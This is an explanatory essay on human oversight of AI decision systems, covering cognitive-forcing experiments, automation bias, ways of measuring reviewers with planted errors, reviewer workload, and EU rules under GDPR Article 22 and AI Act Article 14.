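Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. In the original experiment with AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. Participants had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten.

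A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by stating how much they reduced carbohydrates and how similar they were in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

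| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. But people without any AI did much better on the same questions, so forcing removed less than half of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two.

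Accuracy over all the questions hardly changed, because people who think harder also reject some good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and about 67% with forcing, a loss of about five points, compared with a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for other AIs, forcing would raise accuracy only with an AI that is wrong in more than about one case in five. With an AI that is wrong in one case in twenty, it would lower accuracy by about four points. This is a rough calculation, and the loss on right suggestions could be chance. A hospital might accept lower overall accuracy if a missed error does far more damage than a rejected good suggestion.

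The forcing designs also took more effort, and people rated them as more complex. The more people liked and trusted their design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a company that lets its staff choose their own review screen may end up with the one that catches the fewest errors. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

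Yan (2026) tested answering first more directly in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers in China read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading AI advice was to call on students at random, based on the inference that this student was disengaged.

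When the advice was misleading, trainees who recorded their own answer before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of getting both plan and reason right, compared with those who saw the advice first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). For example, if 40% of answers were right among those who saw the advice first, about 56% would be right among those who answered first. When the advice was good, those who answered first did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half of the advice was misleading, far more than most people would tolerate from a real system.

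The main worry about answering first is that people become attached to their answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether or not it was right. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites older research in which suggestions helped doctors most when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis. In Everett and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw a generally accurate AI's analysis first made better final diagnoses and plans. Answering first is therefore more attractive for catching a system's errors than for getting the most from a good system.

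A question can also serve as a forcing function. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. They found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a key step changed, but that question reduced overreliance less. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking neither.

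### Physicians and a failing heart-sound AI

According to Neely, physicians did not perform better when they formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This was in a trial of 48 physicians using a heart-sound AI whose reliability fell in steps, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In the last block, when the AI's reliability had fallen to zero, the group that answered first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

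The result is odd because by then accepting the AI's answer was always a mistake, so a physician who had become attached to their own answer should have had an advantage.

One possible explanation is that many of those first answers were wrong. In the last block, the researchers mismatched what physicians heard with what they saw, so a physician who relied on the misleading cue could have settled on a wrong answer before seeing the AI's. By contrast, participants in the meal experiment had the evidence in the photograph, and Yan's trainees had it in the text. Forcing can make people use evidence only if they have access to it.

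The 13-point difference between the groups could also be due to chance. If each group had 24 physicians, and their individual scores in the last block had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points.

The physicians' first answers could help distinguish these explanations. If only about half were right, the physicians could not reliably classify these sounds by themselves. If 80% were right and the physicians then abandoned many of those correct answers, they were deferring to the AI despite having answered first.

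Other evidence also suggests that forcing has limits. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people who used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A forecast of violence is also hard to check at the time it is made, so participants may have had little to examine more closely.

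The heart-sound researchers call their findings initial evidence and suggest monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. A physician who uses an AI ten times a week would get about one wrong answer a week if the AI were 90% reliable and four if it were 60% reliable, but might never learn which answers were wrong. A hospital that compares hundreds of the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses would clearly see such a drop in reliability.

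### A nudge with a traffic light

Another remedy is to show reviewers where to look. In a follow-up to their trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups were given the errors, but only one had help spotting them.

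*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* calls this help a nudge. The first part told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, so that they would not expect too much or too little of it. The second part gave each recommendation a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

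Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points over all six cases, so the nudge may have recovered about half of that loss. This estimate is uncertain because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the confidence interval is wide.

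The trial tested both parts together, so it can't show which one worked. Besides nudging physicians, the traffic light gave them new information about which recommendations to doubt. They may have been just as inclined to defer as before, but with a second machine flagging the recommendations they shouldn't trust.

That would still be useful if the checking models are right. The planted errors were probably easier for them to spot than ChatGPT's own errors, since language models can share gaps and misconceptions. If all three checking models share an error, the physician sees a green light beside wrong advice, which may be worse than no light. A trial that used ChatGPT's own errors would show how often this happens. Adding a third group that saw only the benchmark figure would separate the effects of the nudge's two parts.

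### When explanations and confidence scores backfire

An explanation helps only if the reviewer checks it, and checking has to be worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task without help.

Suppose an AI flags an invoice because line 14 repeats line 9. An accountant can check that in seconds and will notice if the lines differ. An explanation that the invoice "fits the supplier's usual pattern" would take an afternoon to check, so the accountant is more likely to treat it as a sign that the AI is reliable, which can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

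The head-scan tool's marks are quick to check, but an all-clear comes with no mark, so explanations help more against false alarms than against omissions. Precise marks also carry a risk, because physicians may rely too much on an AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray, according to a study described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers with a score of 95%, and 950 of them are right. The score is accurate, and a busy reviewer will sensibly check less. But the 50 wrong answers carry the same score, so the reviewer is more likely to accept them. A score is most useful when it is low, because it alerts the reviewer to a doubtful case. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, though, adding a score when the AI was unsure made no significant difference to how well people did.

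More helpful explanations make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study in which an AI broke a data analysis into goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made them better at verifying the result. A tool could also show only the evidence and leave the verdict to the person, as in the fact-checking work at Google DeepMind.

### Changing the job

Other remedies change the reviewer's job instead of the advice on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues propose several, including the six in the table, but do not test them. The last column adds evidence from other sources.

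| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer and larger units of review | Approving steps whose purpose is hard to see | Small faults can hide in a large unit, and nobody stops the work midway | Indirect: Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions |
| Automated pre-checks | Wasting attention on what a machine can judge | Reviewers never see the errors that the filter passes | Tested on planted commands, where a classifier caught far more than people did |
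| Planted errors | Not knowing how many errors reviewers miss | Reviewers' time, and some loss of trust | Tested as a measure in experiments, proposed as a routine |
| Rotation and breaks | Fading attention | More trained staff and more handovers | Proposed; research on vigilance supports the need |
| Regular work without AI | Loss of skill | Slower work, without the AI's help | Proposed; the colonoscopy study suggests the need |
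| Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval | A motive to approve | A second person has to learn the case | Proposed; it follows from the condition of fitting intentions |

People can review work in larger units when it can still be undone. An agent might make 40 edits to a program and then present them as one set of changes, which a developer can compare with the original request. But if one of the steps sends an email to customers, a review at the end comes too late. A company could let the agent batch its edits and still require separate approval for anything sent outside the company.

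Separating roles can remove a conflict of interest, but it adds a salary and can reduce the reviewer's epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who also has to correct unfairness in an AI's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, this conflicts with the manager's task of inviting the strongest ones. An independent reviewer doesn't have this conflict. But when a developer tells an agent to "clean up old branches", an independent reviewer doesn't know which branches the developer meant. Separation makes more sense for hiring or insurance claims, where the file should contain everything the decision needs.

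Incentives can also unintentionally discourage intervention. Sterz and colleagues note that holding reviewers accountable may make them more attentive, but that requiring them to file a report after each override may lead them to let doubtful outputs pass. An employer could even out the effort of approving and overriding by also asking for a short reason for a random sample of approvals.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

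Employers could try to detect careless review by timing it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people work towards it. A reviewer who knows that reviews are timed can leave the page open without reading it.

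Planted errors are harder to game, because the reviewer has to find them. Neely recommends that executives who rely on human review mix known errors into the work, measure how many the reviewers catch and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining.

A single test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Most employers will therefore get a useful estimate for a team sooner than for an individual, and measuring the team also makes the test feel less like a trap.

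The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose a team catches 60% of planted errors and finds 12 real ones in the same month. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 20 real errors (12 ÷ 0.6), and the team missed about eight. The team missed more than that if planted errors are easier to spot. An employer can make planted errors more realistic by copying errors the system has made.

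Planted errors need their own safeguards. Anthropic's planted commands couldn't do any damage, but a hospital that plants a false all-clear needs a reliable way to keep it from reaching a patient's doctor.

### How many outputs people can review

No remedy works if reviewers have too little time for the number of outputs. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people from psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every mark, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks.

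A hospital can work out beforehand whether it has enough reviewers. Suppose the head-scan tool produces 600 reports a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Four reviewers who each spend five hours a day on this work have 1,200 minutes between them, enough for 200 reports, or a third of the total. Reviewing every report would take 12 reviewers.

Requiring a signature on every report doesn't give the hospital's reviewers more time. Either the backlog grows by 400 reports a day, or the reviewers cut each review to two minutes. At five minutes each, the 300,000 denials that ProPublica reported would have taken Cigna's doctors 25,000 hours to review.

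The alternative is to choose which reports to review properly. Suppose earlier checks show that the tool's reports fall into three groups:

| Group | Reports a day | Share with an error | Errors a day | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's score is close to its cut-off | 50 | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| Clear score, but the patient takes blood thinners | 150 | 2% | 3 | 130 |
| All others | 400 | 0.5% | 2 | 20 |

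If a proper review catches 80% of errors, reviewing 200 reports at random would catch about 2.7 of the ten errors a day. Dividing the reviews as in the last column would catch about 6.2. Spending two minutes on each of the 600 reports would catch more only if reviewers still spotted more than 62% of errors in a third of the time.

The 20 daily reviews of apparently safe reports catch an error only about once in two weeks, but they help the hospital check whether its sorting still works. The hospital sorts reports partly by the tool's score, so errors made with high confidence scores end up in the safest group. Over 25 days, reviewers would read 500 randomly chosen reports from this group and find about two errors. If a software update raised the group's error rate from 0.5% to 2%, they would find about eight, and the hospital would know that its groups were out of date.

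Risk also depends on the harm an error would do. A 2% chance of an untreated bleed deserves attention before a 10% chance of a slightly wrong measurement. Sterz and colleagues describe a system that produces a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses. This directs people to uncertain cases, but the hospital still has to account for harm separately.

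The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price to rely almost entirely on sampling. Regulators would test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts would check random samples once it is in use. This would suit clinics with no specialist to spare, where a doctor's routine signature adds little. But checking a random sample mostly protects later patients. In the hospital example, nearly four wrong reports a day would still go out even with reviews divided by risk, and only more reviewers, faster checks or a better tool would reduce that number.

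## What the law asks of the human overseer

A hospital that divides its reviewers' time by risk will send out some reports unread, and the law partly determines whether it may. Two European Union rules cover human involvement in automated systems. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the test is whether a person took part in a decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not apply yet, concerns whether people can oversee a system effectively.

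### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

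The word "solely" in Article 22 creates an incentive to add a human sign-off. If an employee clicks "refuse" on each application the software rejects, the lender can argue that a human made the decision and that the article does not apply.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that argument harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, its first chance to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the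 actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender couldn't explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so companies must comply even if nobody invokes their right under it.

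As with other approval rates, how often a lender follows the score doesn't show whether it relies on the score strongly or weakly. To test this, the lender could give two groups of officers the same 200 files, with high scores attached for one group and low scores for the other. If officers approved 80% of the files with high scores and 15% with low scores, the lender would clearly be relying strongly on the score. Rates of 60% and 50% would suggest that the officers were mostly using other evidence.

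Article 22 may change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the group reported that a draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The present wording applies until they and the European Parliament adopt a final text.

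### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and addresses the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its name. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
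- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure

The deployer, the organisation using the system, has its own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight, but neither expressly deals with a reviewer whose employer rewards fast approvals.

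Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rest of the article describes supervision rather than required approval. EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these areas. Even then, police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded material. The protection offered by a double check depends heavily on what "separately" means, since both checks in Robert Williams's case relied on the same poor video.

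Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date covers employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the later one covers medical devices, which would include a head-scan tool.

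Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### A prepared supervisor or a mandatory signature

Baum and Laux argue, counterintuitively, that a well-run supervisory arrangement may protect people better than a mandatory signature. The wording of Article 22 seems to call for a person in the loop, a requirement that someone who signs off carelessly would still meet, while Article 14 calls for an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense.

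Irreversible harm is a hard test for this argument, because a supervisor who acts too late can't undo the harm. Suppose a patient arrives with signs of a stroke. If a clot has blocked an artery in her brain, a clot-dissolving drug may help her, but if an artery has burst, the drug could kill her. The emergency doctor gives the drug when the head-scan tool reports no bleed.

Suppose a hurried radiologist who must sign every report catches 10% of the missed bleeds. A well-prepared supervisor recognises 80% of them, but she protects the patient only if her warning arrives before the doctor gives the drug. If half her warnings arrive in time, she protects 40% of these patients. If the doctor acts within minutes and only one warning in ten arrives in time, she protects 8%, fewer than the radiologist does. The supervisor does better than the radiologist only if more than one warning in eight (10%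 ÷ 80%) arrives in time.

The comparison is also between a good supervisor and a bad signer. If the well-prepared radiologist had to approve each report and still recognised 80% of the missed bleeds, she would catch all of those before the doctor acted, because the doctor would have to wait for her approval. But every stroke patient would have to wait too, and brain tissue dies during the delay. She would also have to read every report, which could make her less attentive.

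A hospital could reduce both problems by holding a report for approval only when a doctor is about to give the drug based on it, and supervising the rest. Baum and Laux's argument against approvals signed without real review is sound where supervisors can act in time, but it is not a reason to remove a required approval just before an irreversible act.

### A duty to make people aware of their bias

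Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, and they found little in its legislative history to explain the choice.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between who has the duty to address automation bias and who controls its causes. The Act expressly requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, and the provider controls the interface and instructions. But the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the deployer sets the workload and trains the staff. Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 should be read together, so that a deployer must also enable awareness as far as it controls the causes. No court can test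 that reading until the high-risk rules apply.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty with just a paragraph in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Under this reading, a regulator would have to prove that an oversight measure had failed.

That would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval does not prove bias, since careful people also make mistakes. Recreating a workplace as an experiment would usually cost too much. For many decisions, nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

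They illustrate the last problem with a hiring tool whose provider promises that it will select minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, though with groups this small, one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer could still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. If she accepts the list, it's hard to show whether she deferred to the tool or made a sound judgement.

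Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could study what overseers knew about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Some records should exist, because deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them. Planted errors would provide better evidence. A rule requiring deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch would be easier to enforce than a duty about what overseers are thinking, although it would not settle disputes about fairness.

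A focus on automation bias alone could also lead providers to encourage overseers to reject too much good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the coming standards to refer to current research on all the relevant biases. They add that meeting the AI Act's duties wouldn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. A lender with well-trained overseers could still be making automated decisions under that law if the score is decisive.

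### Twelve flawed assumptions

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, published *TechDispatch #2/2025*, which lists common mistakes about oversight with an example for each.

| Flawed assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
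| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon's medical chatbot missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate on mammograms |
| A system with a human supervisor makes no automated decisions | Police in Durham frequently followed a tool's rating of suspects' risk of reoffending |
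| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the UK exam regulator's 2020 grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic flight-control function |
| Operators have suitable ways to override the system | Overworked staff at Polish job centres had little guidance on correcting its profiles |
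| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments that many doctors lacked time to challenge |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in reading scores for partner violence |
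| Operators are able to do it | Uber's test operator was watching television before the fatal crash |
| Operators intend to reduce the risk | Australian welfare staff worked to targets that rewarded the number of debt notices |

The examples illustrate each mistake but don't measure how common it is, and several fit more than one row. Some managers at the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides, so their staff lacked authority as well as guidance.

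The fourth row is the most relevant to Article 22. The EDPS advises deployers to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, although the EDPS offers it as practical guidance, not an interpretation of the law.

The EDPS also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow fair recommendations more than unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The power to override an AI may do little for applicants if the people who hold it put their company first.

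### Who takes the blame

Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then legitimise a faulty system, because having a reviewer makes the system seem safe enough to adopt. When it causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the output.

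Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In Poland, this would have meant testing, before the system went into use, whether job-centre staff with a normal caseload could correct wrong profiles.

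One difficulty is that existing procedures don't have to pass such a test. Suppose unaided officials wrongly refuse 12% of benefit claims, and officials with an algorithm wrongly refuse 8%, even though they catch few of its errors. An agency that had to prove its oversight effective before using the algorithm might have to keep the worse procedure. Comparing the whole arrangement with current practice would avoid this and still show when reviewers add nothing.

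The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure despite having had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the plane. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Elish writes that jumping into an emergency at the last minute is "something humans do not do well".

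The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her account. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Only the operator faced criminal punishment, after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023, although the NTSB had also found serious failures by the company. But she was more than a scapegoat, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road.

### What a human decision-maker adds

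A person can notice circumstances that the data leave out, although Green and Elish give good reasons to distrust nominal oversight. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even after she lost her job, so she seems to owe money.

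An official who read her payslips would quickly see the mistake. But the EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review because management put volume before accuracy.

An appeal lets the person affected present such facts. It works only if the reviewer can consider new evidence and change the result. Because few people appeal, reviewing appeals takes far less time than reviewing every decision, but it also means appeals can't be the only protection, as Cigna's denials showed.

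Somebody also has to answer for a wrong decision. Software can't lose its job or pay compensation, and the person harmed may want reasons from someone with the power to put things right. The person held responsible could be the manager who chose the system, could have withdrawn it and set the caseload, rather than the clerk who clicked "approve". Holding that manager responsible would partly address Elish's concern.

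The case for a human decision-maker is even stronger in court. Laux and Ruschemeier note that no standard outside legal procedure can establish whether a judgment was correct. A ruling's validity depends partly on how the court reaches it, so even a system that predicted judges' rulings perfectly would not obviously be able to replace a judge.

### Weapons

In the debate on autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" requires more than a person's presence. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out three elements in a 2015 primer. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. Third, designers have tested the weapon, and operators are trained to control it effectively. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a conscious decision at a gate, but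 lacked much of the information and training required by the second and third elements.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows the level to vary by situation.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke (2026) describes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broad aim with no rule about who must approve an attack or what they must know. Even Bessent's version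 requires only that a human be involved, so an officer who approves a target after a few seconds would satisfy it.
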